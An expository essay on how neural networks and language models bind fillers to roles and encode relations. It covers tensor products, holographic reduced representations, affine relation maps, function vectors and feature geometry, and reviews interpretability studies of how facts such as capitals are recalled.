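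A vector could also use features such as "John-agent" and "Mary-patient". The labels "John-agent" and "John-patient" share a word, but the features have no more in common with each other than either has with "has a handle". A network could therefore have one without the other. Like "dog as chaser" and "cat as chased", these features also don't show which participants belong to the same event.

More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would solve this problem, but the network would need roughly as many of them as there are sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds since the universe began. Even these features couldn't distinguish "John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally" from "Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary".

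### Conjunctive units that share the work

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, in *Distributed Representations* (1986), had described a more economical scheme, with a separate group of units for each role. To represent that chimpanzees like onions, the network has the patterns for chimpanzees in its "agent" group and for onions in its "patient" group. With our vectors, the dog chasing the cat is (1, 0, 0, 1) and the cat chasing the dog is (0, 1, 1, 0), where the first two numbers represent the chaser and the last two represent the animal being chased.

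Giving each position its own group of units records who did what to whom, but what a network learns about a word in one position may not carry over to another. Phillips (2000), in *Constituent similarity and systematicity*, explains that if each word has its own input unit, a standard network trains the weights for each position independently, so it has to be trained on every word in every position. Giving similar words similar vectors helps, because training on "red" then carries over to "blue". But this doesn't explain how people who have only ever thought of mango as a fruit can hear that John painted the chair mango and tell you what colour the chair is.

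O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, argue that a network does not need a separate unit for each combination of features. They start with six units, for red, green, blue, square, circle and triangle. A red square beside a green circle activates the same four units as a red circle beside a green square. They then add a seventh unit that responds to a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle. This unit is off for the first display and on for the second, and it is enough to distinguish every such pair of displays in which the two objects differ in both colour and shape.

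The seventh unit is conjunctive, but it doesn't stand for any one combination. When it is on, we also need to look at the other six units to tell which combination is present.

O'Reilly and Busby also trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a 4 × 4 grid, such as what was in a given place or whether one object was above the other. The network had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible displays. After training on about a quarter of the displays, it was right about 95% of the time when familiar objects appeared in places where it hadn't seen them. With two objects it had never seen, its error rate levelled off at about 15%. Many of the hidden units responded to loose combinations of object, place and relation, while others responded to a place regardless of what was in it.

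The small number of units is less impressive than it sounds, because 200 units can have vastly more than 62,400 patterns of activity. The generalisation is better evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn, because a network that had learned each display separately would have failed on new ones. But this shows only that a network can learn to be fairly systematic, and Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked why minds always are.

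### Multiplying fillers by roles

Smolensky's *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990), which began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn, offered a general rule for building conjunctive codes. The network has one vector for each filler, such as the dog, and one for each role, such as the chaser. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The resulting grid of products is the *tensor product* of the two vectors, written dog ⊗ chaser. To represent a whole event, the network adds the grids for all the event's bindings.

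Let the dog and the chaser both be (1, 0), and let the cat and the chased both be (0, 1). Then dog ⊗ chaser has a 1 in the top left and zeros elsewhere, and cat ⊗ chased has a 1 in the bottom right. Their sum represents the dog chasing the cat:

| | Chaser | Chased |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 1 |

When the cat chases the dog, the sum is cat ⊗ chaser + dog ⊗ chased:

| | Chaser | Chased |
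|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |

To find who is chasing, we multiply the matrix by the chaser's vector, (1, 0). This picks out the first column, which is (1, 0), the dog, in the first matrix and (0, 1), the cat, in the second. Multiplying by the dog's vector from the left instead picks out the first row, which gives the dog's role. The matrix still counts as a single vector, since we can write its four numbers in a line.

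The role vectors needn't be perpendicular. Suppose the vector for the chased is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). The matrix for the dog chasing the cat then has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (1, 0.6), which is the dog plus 0.6 of the cat. Smolensky calls this contamination *intrusion*, and for role vectors of equal length, its size equals the cosine of the angle between them. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) instead removes it and gives (1, 0), the dog alone. Every role has a vector that does this as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

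A network with more roles than dimensions can't meet that condition, but its performance declines gradually. Smolensky calculates how many bindings a network with random role vectors can hold before the total intrusion from other bindings is as large as the correct answer. This number grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. By his formula, which he considers very conservative, role vectors with 1,000 dimensions allow about 40 bindings.

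The tensor product still needs the right choice of roles. If a dog chases a cat while a horse chases a mouse, the sum of the four animal-role bindings doesn't show which animals belong to the same chase. Smolensky describes the same confusion with pairs of letters, and notes that it disappears if the first letter's role is to come before that particular second letter. Here, that means binding the animals directly to each other, as dog ⊗ cat + horse ⊗ mouse. A third factor can specify the relation, so that chase ⊗ dog ⊗ cat differs from feed ⊗ dog ⊗ cat. The code then includes a sign for the relation, while the order of the other two factors shows who is chasing whom.

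### Compressed bindings and binding by timing

Tensor products grow quickly as more vectors are combined. The product of two vectors of 1,000 numbers has a million numbers, and the product of three has a billion. *Biological cognition*, a chapter on how neurons could encode sentence structure, suggests that this growth is the main reason modellers didn't adopt Smolensky's scheme more widely. A network would also need to handle representations of different sizes, perhaps without any indication of how large the next one would be.

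Several later schemes compress the result to the length of the original vectors. Tony Plate's *holographic reduced representations* use circular convolution, which adds the cells of the matrix along its diagonals, wrapping around at the edges. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this means adding the top left to the bottom right and the top right to the bottom left. The dog chasing the cat becomes (2, 0), and the cat chasing the dog becomes (0, 2).

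These vectors still distinguish the two events, but compression has given the dog as chaser and the cat as chased, each taken alone, the same vector, (1, 0). Long random vectors are very unlikely to coincide like this, but unbinding still gives only an approximation of the filler, which the system has to match to the nearest stored vector. The approximation gets worse as the system packs more structure into a vector of fixed length, so it can nest sentences only so deeply before errors appear. *Biological cognition* counts this limit in the scheme's favour, because a theory of cognition should account for people's failures as well as their successes.

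The main rival to conjunctive codes is synchronous firing, in which "dog" fires in step with "chaser" and "cat" with "chased". This spreads the record over time instead of putting it in one vector. But the two are closely related. Smolensky describes a network that receives one filler and its role at a time, while its binding units multiply each pair and add up the results. A sequence of synchronous pairs would therefore produce the same matrix as a conjunctive code.

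### Is the matrix a set of features or a relation?

The top-left cell in the tables above is 1 when the dog is the chaser and 0 when it isn't. A researcher who recorded from that cell alone would reasonably call it a conjunctive feature for "dog as chaser". Smolensky similarly interprets each unit as representing the conjunction of a feature of the filler and a feature of the role.

Now suppose a second network uses (0.71, 0.71) for both the dog and the chaser, and (0.71, −0.71) for both the cat and the chased. (The exact value is 1/√2.) Multiplying and adding as before gives these matrices, written as pairs of rows:

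| | Dog chases cat | Cat chases dog |
|---|---|---|
| First network | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 1), (1, 0) |
| Second network | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, −1) |

Both networks have the same matrix when the dog chases the cat. But in the second network, the top-left cell is 1 whichever animal is chasing, and only the bottom-right cell changes. We can't tell from this matrix alone what a cell stands for, because that depends on the vectors the network uses for fillers and roles.

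The second network does have a feature for "dog as chaser" if we allow features to be directions. Adding up all four cells and halving the total gives 1 when the dog is chasing and 0 when the cat is, and a linear probe could learn to do this. In this sense, every tensor product code has conjunctive features. They differ from features that a network learns one by one because they are related by a rule:

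similarity of (f ⊗ r) and (g ⊗ s) = (similarity of f and g) × (similarity of r and s)

Similarity here is the inner product. If the vectors for a wolf and a dog have a similarity of 0.8, and the role vectors have length 1, then "wolf as chaser" and "dog as chaser" also have a similarity of 0.8, so what the network has learned about dogs as chasers will partly carry over to wolves. But in our example, the dog and the cat are perpendicular and so are the two roles. Different bindings therefore have a similarity of zero, and the four bindings could just as well be four features that the network learned separately.

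The answer then depends on what later steps do with the matrix. A unit that reads only the top-left cell of the first network's matrix uses that cell as a conjunctive feature. Another step might multiply the matrix by a role vector from elsewhere, such as the one for "chaser" when someone asks who was chasing. That step would return the chaser equally well whether it was a dog, a horse or a violin, so it uses the matrix as a record of which filler goes with which role.

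Smolensky also points out that the numbers in the matrix could be the strengths of connections instead of the activities of units. Suppose there is a unit for each animal and a unit for each role, and the four cells are the strengths of the connections between them. Activating "chaser" would then activate "dog". In this version, the same matrix is a relation among representations, because it records how strongly each animal's unit is connected to each role's unit.

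According to Smolensky, a fully linear network behaves in essentially the same way whether one cell or many cells carry a binding, apart from how it learns and how it responds to damage. This equivalence doesn't hold for networks with nonlinear units, such as transformers, where the choice can matter a great deal.

### Are the constituents really there?

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, replied that tensor products don't have constituents in the sense Fodor and Pylyshyn required. In a Classical representation, the parts are present whenever the whole is. Nobody can write "the dog chased the cat" without writing "dog". But a network can have the matrix for the chase without having the dog's vector active anywhere. The matrix equals the sum of two bindings, but it also equals other sums, just as 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4. On their view, constituents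 that aren't present can't cause anything, so they can't explain why a network treats related thoughts alike.

Our two networks illustrate this objection because they use different vectors for the dog and the cat but produce the same matrix. Smolensky argues that a network can process structure without first taking it apart. He describes operations on structures as mathematical relations between whole patterns of activity, rather than as a series of steps on symbols. For example, multiplying the first network's matrix by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps its columns, so that it represents the cat chasing the dog instead of the dog chasing the cat. The same multiplication would reverse the roles of any other pair of animals, and the dog's vector never appears by itself in the process.

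By 1997, Smolensky was proposing that the vectors encode Classical tree structures. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, objected that the trees can explain why thought is systematic only if they are present, not just encoded. *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma in which a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity or explains it by implementing a language of thought, and so isn't an alternative to one. Smolensky wanted a position in between. He thought that symbolic descriptions of what a network does are often useful, but that a network that merely implemented a symbol system would be just as brittle as the symbol system.

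The column swap is a good answer to the worry about causes, because its effect depends on which animal is bound to which role. Whether the result counts as an implementation of a language of thought depends partly on what we take that phrase to require.

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that, even if the constituents were present, tensor products would only allow a network to be systematic, and nothing about the architecture would require it to be. Hadley observes that if this argument is sound, it is doubtful that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's. The argument may also count against symbol systems. A symbol system with a rule that allows "dog" only before the verb would have real constituents but no way to represent the cat chasing the dog.

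### What a search for features would find

Wattenberg and Viégas ask what would happen if researchers used tools such as sparse autoencoders on a network that binds concepts in one of these ways. They start with *additive matrix binding*, which represents an ordered pair as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices, and x and y could be the vectors for the chaser and the chased. Binding a filler to a fixed role by tensor product or circular convolution is a special case, because both amount to multiplying the filler by a fixed matrix. Attention layers do something similar when they transform information from one token's vector and add it to another's.

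A sparse autoencoder trained on such vectors would probably learn two features for each concept, one for the concept transformed by A and one for the concept transformed by B. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates *echo features*. A network with 10,000 concepts would appear to have 20,000 features, and a researcher who found "dog as chaser" and "dog as chased" among them might conclude that the network had learned each one separately. The researcher could test this by checking whether a single matrix converts many features into their duplicates. If it does, the network is probably composing them by a rule.

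Echo features could also mislead anyone trying to change a model's behaviour. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to each token's vector. Toxic content would then have two directions, one for the current token and one for the previous token. A probe trained on a harmless last word might find only the previous-token direction and still predict toxic output well. But subtracting that direction might do little if the model's next word depends mostly on the current-token direction.

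Tensor products would cause a bigger problem. If a network multiplies two vectors that can each contain any of 10,000 features and compresses the result, it has up to 100 million possible combined features. Many would be too rare for a sparse autoencoder to find. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that it might find "inspiring" and "architecture" but miss "inspiring architecture", and they call such missing features *dark matter*. They see a possible sign of such combinations in a 2023 study of a language model, which found separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. If researchers could factor such features automatically, they might recover a much shorter list of basic ones.

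These are conjectures about idealised networks. The evidence that trained networks use tensor-like binding was mixed when Wattenberg and Viégas wrote in 2024. One study had found little sign of it in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but another had found something like it in recurrent networks.

Shared identifiers would be even harder to find. The values that mark two tokens as belonging together can be effectively random and differ between texts, so no direction would have a stable meaning that a sparse autoencoder or an ordinary probe could detect.

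## How do language models encode lasting facts such as capitals and languages?

Shared identifiers link tokens within a single text, so they don't explain how models encode lasting relations. When a model reads "The capital of France is", it has to get from its vector for France to the word "Paris". When the prompt is about France's language instead, the model has to get from a similar vector to "French". Researchers have described this step as adding a vector, as multiplying by a matrix, and as doing both.

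### Offsets, matrices and affine maps

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that several relations between words, including the one between a country and its capital, roughly corresponded to adding a fixed vector, or *offset*, to a word's vector (recounted in Xia and Kalita, 2025, *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*). The word vectors came from networks that had learned to predict words from their contexts. For example, if the vector for France were (2, 1) and the vector for Paris were (3, 4), the offset would be (1, 3). Adding it to Poland's vector, (5, 2), would give (6, 5), and the nearest word vector to that point should be Warsaw's.

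An offset, such as the vector that took models from "Poland" to "Warsaw", could be either a relation among representations or a stored relation sign, so it fits two of the four carriers.

An exact offset can't represent every relation. If adding b to "hot" gives "cold" and adding b to "cold" gives "hot", then 2b is zero, so the two words have the same vector. If adding b to the vectors of two musicians gives "trumpet" both times, the musicians have the same vector. In practice, these problems are less severe because the result only has to be nearer to the right answer than to any other.

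A matrix has neither limitation, since it can swap two vectors or map many vectors to the same one. In *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton represented each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. In one example, they placed the numbers 0 to 9 evenly around a circle. The matrix for "+3" rotates a vector by 108 degrees, which takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. A system trained on 70 of the 90 possible sums found an equivalent arrangement and got all 90 right.

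The same method learned family relationships. It could infer both of Colin's aunts from the rest of the family tree, even when the training data left out every statement of who they were. With a larger family, most of its errors came from treating "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which wrongly counts a man as his own brother. Paccanaro and Hinton blamed the lack of an explicit mechanism for variable binding. Their matrices are relation signs, because each is a separate item that stands for one relation, but they are also operations that the system applies to concepts.

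Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for similar operations in models that nobody had designed to contain them. They approximated the step from subject to object by an *affine map*, which combines a matrix with a constant vector:

o ≈ Ws + b

For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which a model should complete with "trumpet", the terms are:

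- s, the vector at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer
- o, the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "trumpet"
- W, a matrix for the relation of playing an instrument, which turns differences between musicians into differences between answers
- b, a constant vector for the relation, which is the same for every musician

To estimate W, Hernandez and colleagues calculated how much each number in o would change if each number in s changed slightly. The table of these rates is called the *Jacobian*. They then chose b to make the formula exact for that example. If s and o were single numbers, with s = 3 giving o = 10 and o rising twice as fast as s, then W would be 2 and b would be 10 − 2 × 3 = 4. The formula would predict 12 for s = 4, which is right only if the rate stays the same. They averaged W and b over eight examples of each relation, and multiplied W by a constant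 because the formula otherwise underestimated how much the output would change.

They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the formula reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. It did badly on others, such as the CEO of a company. A simple offset, s + b, did worse than the full formula.

W and b are summaries that Hernandez and colleagues calculated, not an operation they found in the network. W and b describe how the rest of the network treats a musician's vector when the prompt already contains the words "plays the". The researchers also used W in reverse to work out how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". Such changes often worked, but they altered the subject's vector and kept the relation fixed, so they didn't test whether an operation carries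 the relation.

### What the maps extract

How much each term of the formula matters depends on the relation. Xia and Kalita compared Ws + b with Ws alone in GPT-J. For 14 relations between forms of words, such as singular and plural, the full formula matched the model's answer 95% of the time and the matrix alone 90%. For other relations, such as the usual colour of a thing, the full formula matched 61% of the time and the matrix alone 40%. In another model, Llama-7b, the matrix alone got only 19% of colours right, while adding a constant vector to s got 45%. The matrix therefore accounts for most of the formula's success with plurals, while colours are closer to the old offsets.

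*The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) examines whether each relation needs its own matrix. The 47 matrices for GPT-J contain about 788 million numbers. The researchers trained a compact structure with fewer than a million numbers to generate all 47 matrices, and the resulting maps gave more correct answers than maps estimated from Jacobians. The comparison favours the compact structure because it learned from many more facts, but it shows that the maps have much in common.

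Christ and colleagues applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation to find out what the maps have in common. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personality trait were nearly interchangeable, and each was about 65% accurate on the others' subjects. Maps for relations whose answers are countries also worked on one another's subjects. Some overlaps had nothing to do with meaning. For example, the map for the first letter of a word worked on superlatives, probably because "biggest" and "big" can begin with the same token.

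Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract properties, such as an associated country, instead of distinguishing one relation from another. This favours the view that individual features in the subject's vector carry these facts, but it doesn't explain how a model distinguishes relations that involve the same property. Marie Curie was born in Poland and worked in France, and a map that extracted "the country associated with this person" would give the same answer whether the question was where she was born or where she worked.

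Another study supports the idea that the answer can be present before the model sees the question. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and the smaller Gemma-2-2B about the language, tense, truth and subjectivity of sentences. They then trained a linear probe to predict each model's answers from its vector for the sentence without the question. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the probe scored about 0.9 or higher for tense and truth in both models. For language, it scored 0.98 in Llama but only 0.62 in Gemma. For subjectivity, it did no better than chance in Gemma.

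The Jacobian method missed several of these cases, so its failure on a relation doesn't prove that the answer is absent from the subject's vector. But past tense is a property of one sentence, so it isn't surprising that a feature of the sentence's own vector can represent it. The result is weaker evidence about relations between two things, such as France and Paris.

### Does the subject's vector already contain the answer?

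*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vector for France could encode Paris and French separately. In the paper's simplest construction, a subject's vector has one block of numbers for each relation. For France, the "capital of" block encodes Paris and the "language of" block encodes French. A small network inside the transformer receives this vector together with a token for the relation and passes on only the matching block.

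This construction is Smolensky's tensor product with relations as roles, since France's vector amounts to Paris ⊗ capital + French ⊗ language. "Paris as capital" is therefore a conjunctive feature that the model composes by a rule. The token for "capital of" is a relation sign that determines which feature the reader selects, so the construction uses three of the four carriers at once.

The researchers proved that the vectors can be short, because doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions for each relation. They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether training would find the same solution. With 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall. When the researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, which forced the network to store the facts elsewhere, it needed 512 dimensions.

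Ravfogel and colleagues also separated the facts from the mechanism that selects them. They froze a trained network, replaced all the facts with new random ones, and calculated new subject vectors that encoded the new answers in the old format. The frozen network answered many of the new questions correctly even though it had never encountered these facts, so it must have learned a general way of selecting an answer.

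The mistakes of smaller networks also fit the theory. With too few dimensions, the blocks have to overlap, so a network should sometimes select the wrong answer from the right subject's vector, much like answering "French" when asked for the capital of France. Such mistakes made up 78–84% of errors, whereas random guessing would produce them less than 1% of the time.

The evidence from ordinary language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes to predict answers from the subject's vector, using facts from a benchmark based on Wikipedia. In three models, the probes were right 53–55% of the time, compared with 14–18% for always choosing the most common answer. Probes alone can't show that the models select answers the way the small networks do.

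In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) asked why the affine formula works for some relations and not others. In Olmo-3-7B, the formula reproduced the model's answer for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. The researchers suspected that the vector for a country already makes its capital prominent, while the vector for a person rarely does this for the person's father. They considered this more likely than the explanation that the capital relation is simpler for the model to compute.

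They tested this with an *entity lens*, which estimates what a model is ready to output about a subject when no particular relation is in question. For France, the procedure is:

1. Put other countries into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and calculate how changes in each country's vector would change the model's output.
2. Subtract each of those countries' vectors from France's vector, apply the corresponding Jacobian to the difference, and average the results.
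3. Rank every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the result favours it.
4. Find the rank of "Paris", the answer that the model gives when someone does ask for the capital.

Although nothing in the first three steps mentions capitals, the model's answer typically ranked about 7th for capitals, compared with around 32,000th for the CEOs of companies.

Across 28 relations, the lens's ranking of the answers predicted how well the affine formula would work, with a Spearman correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean that both scores put the relations in the same order). The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out one type of subject at a time. It didn't depend on how many subjects shared an answer or on how likely the model was to output the answer without any subject.

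In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The wording of the neutral prompt mattered in at least one of them, Qwen3 8B, where adding a line break at the start raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. On that model, a simpler method, which applies the model's output layer directly to the subject's vector, did better than the entity lens, with a correlation of 0.79. The simpler method doesn't use the relation either, so its result supports the same conclusion about the subject's vector but gives less reason to prefer the entity lens.

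The formula also did better when answers appeared more often in Olmo's training documents, with a correlation of 0.57. Frequency may explain part of the result, perhaps because models learn to associate subjects more strongly with common answers. The formula did better than the lens predicted for people's universities, largely because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, whichever university they had attended.

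The correlation is good evidence that the formula's success depends on how prominent the answer is in the subject's vector, but it doesn't show that the vector for France represents Paris *as the capital*. The vector for Australia could make both "Canberra" and "Sydney" likely just because both are associated with Australia, and then something else would have to identify the capital.

### Which term carries the relation?

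Rohweder and colleagues tested the formula's parts on 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. They combined the constant b for one relation, capital or largest city, with the subject term Ws for the other. The usual formula for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of the 22 countries. With the same constant but the subject term for largest cities, it still gave the correct capital for 12. The constant alone gave no correct capitals.

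It may seem odd that a constant could help choose Canberra over Sydney for Australia, and also Ottawa over Toronto for Canada. It could do this by favouring capitals in general, while the subject term favours cities associated with the country. With made-up scores, Australia might look like this:

| Candidate | Subject term for Australia | Constant for capitals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 2 | 6 |
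| Sydney | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Paris | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A constant for largest cities would favour Sydney and Paris instead, so the answer would be Sydney. In the experiment, the formula for largest cities also gave 12 correct answers with its own subject term, but only 8 with the subject term for capitals, so the two terms are not fully interchangeable. Replacing the subject term with a version of the entity lens worked even less well, giving 7 correct capitals and 4 correct largest cities, though for the sports that athletes play it did almost as well as the original term.

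These results favour a relation sign, because the constant stands for the relation and works with different subject terms. They also support individual features, since the subject's vector supplies the candidates. But the test recombined parts of an approximation, and the researchers didn't insert the constant into the model as it ran. The sample was also small, and they chose the scaling factor after looking at an earlier version of the test that used some of the same countries.

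This way of combining terms depends on the right answers having something in common, as capitals do. It would not work well for teachers and students. Socrates taught Plato and Plato taught Aristotle, so Plato's vector might favour both Socrates and Aristotle. Adding a constant that favoured teachers wouldn't help to identify Plato's teacher, because Aristotle was a teacher too. Plato's vector would have to contain something like "Socrates as teacher", or W would have to differ between the two relations. Rohweder and colleagues wanted to compare a person's father with the person's mother, because both answers are people, but the formula almost never gave the right answer for either.

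### Vectors that stand for a relation

In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) took the vector at the last token of one prompt and copied it into the same place in a second prompt, using four models. In one test, the first prompt asked for the language of Japan and the second for the capital of France. The model should then answer "French" if the copied vector carried only the relation, or "Japanese" if it carried the answer. At the layer where the relation transferred best, the models applied the first prompt's relation to the second prompt's subject in 79–86% of cases and gave the first prompt's answer in at most 11%.

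In later layers, the copied vector did carry the answer. In the 32-layer Llama-3-8B, copying first changed the relation in more than 40% of cases at layer 10, but it didn't change the subject that often until layer 20. The subject's own token held information about the subject much earlier. Replacing France's vector there with Japan's in the early layers changed the answer to Japan's 90–100% of the time. Agarwal's results fit a process in which the last token first acquires the relation and later receives information from the country's token. A 2023 study by Mor Geva and colleagues found the same order by blocking attention between tokens.

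This passes one of the main tests for a relation sign, because replacing the vector changes the relation while keeping the subject. Copying a whole vector could transfer other things too, so Agarwal also calculated the average difference between prompts about two relations and added only that difference. In the middle layers, this changed the relation in 62–77% of cases. The vector could still mean "name a language" rather than "name the language of this country", since both would produce the same answer for a country with one main language.

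Other researchers have extracted relation signs from prompts that never name the relation. Such a prompt might list "France: Paris" and "Japan: Tokyo" and end with "Poland:", so the model has to infer the relation from the pairs. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that a model often compresses the examples into a single vector, which then determines how it processes the new item.

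Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from the outputs of a few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. They ran GPT-J on lists with scrambled answers, such as "France: Tokyo", and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average on correct lists. For each task, they then added up the average outputs of the ten heads that did most to restore the right answer, and called the sum the task's *function vector*.

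Adding this vector while GPT-J processed a single word with no examples raised its accuracy on six tasks, including capitals, from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the larger Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences very unlike the original lists.

A function vector indicates which relation to use, and later layers carry out the operation. This is the clearest case of a finding that needs two carriers, here the vector and the layers that use it. Researchers add function vectors to a model's activations, as they do with offsets from subject to answer, but the two are different. No fixed offset can take "hot" to "cold" and also "cold" to "hot", whereas the function vector for opposites works in both directions. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers, which suggests that later layers must still process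 them.

Later work has made it less clear that a single vector stands for each relation. According to *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when they come from different question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice. Other attention heads produce vectors that are more stable across formats, but those heads don't drive the model's performance. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to be effective only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer. They are therefore more limited than a written word like "capital", which can stand for the same relation anywhere on a page.

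*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) raises a different doubt by conjecturing that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, a vector made from the pairs France and Paris, and Japan and Tokyo, might work like one more example for the model to imitate, without representing "capital of" in general. The wrong-subject test in Agarwal's study is harder to explain this way because its prompt named the relation.

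Attention heads also carry information about the relation when a model recalls facts in ordinary text. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) compared several parts of a model's activations and found that linear probes identified the relation comparatively well from the contributions of individual heads. The probes' accuracy varied with how specific the relation was and how many heads the information was spread across.

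The features that mark relations most cleanly are ones that researchers trained to do so. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) taught GPT-2, a small language model, facts about 1,000 invented people. They then froze the model and trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations, reserving one feature, or *slot*, for each of six relations, such as birth date, university and city of work. They used labelled questions to train each slot to respond to its own relation, and left about 10,000 other features unassigned.

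When GPT-2 was answering a question about someone's birth date, adding the direction for the university slot could make it name the person's university instead. Such swaps produced exactly the right answer in 85% of cases at the sixth layer, according to the detailed results, though the abstract gives 94.8%. Two of the relations, city of birth and city of work, both have a city as the answer. Only 16 of the 154 failed swaps were attempts to switch to the city of work, which suggests that this slot encodes more than "name a city".

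Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the match between slots and relations comes from their training and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises its activations. Without the part of the training that assigned relations to slots, the match fell to chance and only 5% of swaps worked. But the labels used in training can't explain the whole result, because GPT-2 was frozen and had never learned to respond to the slots. Its activation space must already have contained directions that change which fact it recalls. An ordinary sparse autoencoder spread each relation over hundreds or thousands of features instead of isolating those directions, so someone searching its features for a single "university" feature would probably not have found one.

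## Does the arrangement of concept vectors carry relations that no single feature carries?

In 2024, some interpretability researchers argued that even a perfect list of a network's features, with the texts that activate each one, would omit where the feature vectors lie relative to one another. Someone with only the list could build a copy of the activation space in which the right features were active on every text. But they would have to choose the vectors' positions at random, so the copy would lack any information the original positions held.

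### Days of the week on a circle

The favourite example was the days of the week. As Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) recount in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models' vectors for the seven days lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. If the days were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 51 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, would then depend on how far apart the days are:

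| Distance between two days | Cosine on the circle | Cosine if all days were perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.62 | 0 |
| Two days | −0.22 | 0 |
| Three days | −0.90 | 0 |

Someone who didn't know the order of the days could learn from the cosines between their vectors, but not from the labels "Monday" and "Tuesday", that these two days are neighbours. The cosines don't show which neighbour comes next, since Monday is as close to Sunday as it is to Tuesday. A network could find the next day by rotating Monday's vector 51 degrees in a fixed direction, much as Paccanaro and Hinton's matrix for "+3" rotates numbers around a circle.

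The cosine of every pair of features, together with the vectors' lengths, would fix the whole arrangement except for rotation and reflection. But with these cosines added, the list would include relations among features as well as features, so anyone who adds them accepts the point of the 2024 argument.

Striking shapes may be rare. Engels and colleagues looked through about 2,000 groups of features in Mistral-7B, and only the days of the week and the months clearly formed such a shape. A looser order is more common. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that features that tend to be active in the same documents also lie near one another, so features for code and mathematics occupy their own region.

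### Why the shapes might arise

Perhaps words that occur together simply get related vectors, whether or not the model ever needs the arrangement. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words in passages of Wikipedia and then reconstruct the lists. It had 10,000 words to represent in far fewer dimensions, so their vectors couldn't all be perpendicular. To reconstruct word i, the network calculates:

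ReLU(|wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

Here w is a word's vector, f is 1 if the word is in the passage and 0 if it isn't, and b is a constant. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The sum in the middle is *interference*, the effect of the passage's other words on the reconstruction of word i.

Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help a network, although researchers have usually treated it as noise that the network must keep small or filter out. Suppose the vector for "Christmas" has a squared length of 0.9, its inner product with the vector for "December" is 0.4, and the constant is −0.4. The result for "Christmas" is 0.5 if the passage contains only "Christmas" and 0.9 if it contains both words. If it contains only "December", the result is 0, so the network doesn't wrongly add "Christmas" to the list.

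These numbers are made up, but the trained network behaved similarly. It reconstructed "Beatles" very poorly when no other word was present, and other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles".

The months formed a circle in this network. January occurs in passages with February or December more often than in passages with August, and Prieto and colleagues found the same circle when they analysed the word lists without a network. When they gave the network more dimensions, the months' vectors became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The circle therefore saved space, but the network didn't need it to represent months.

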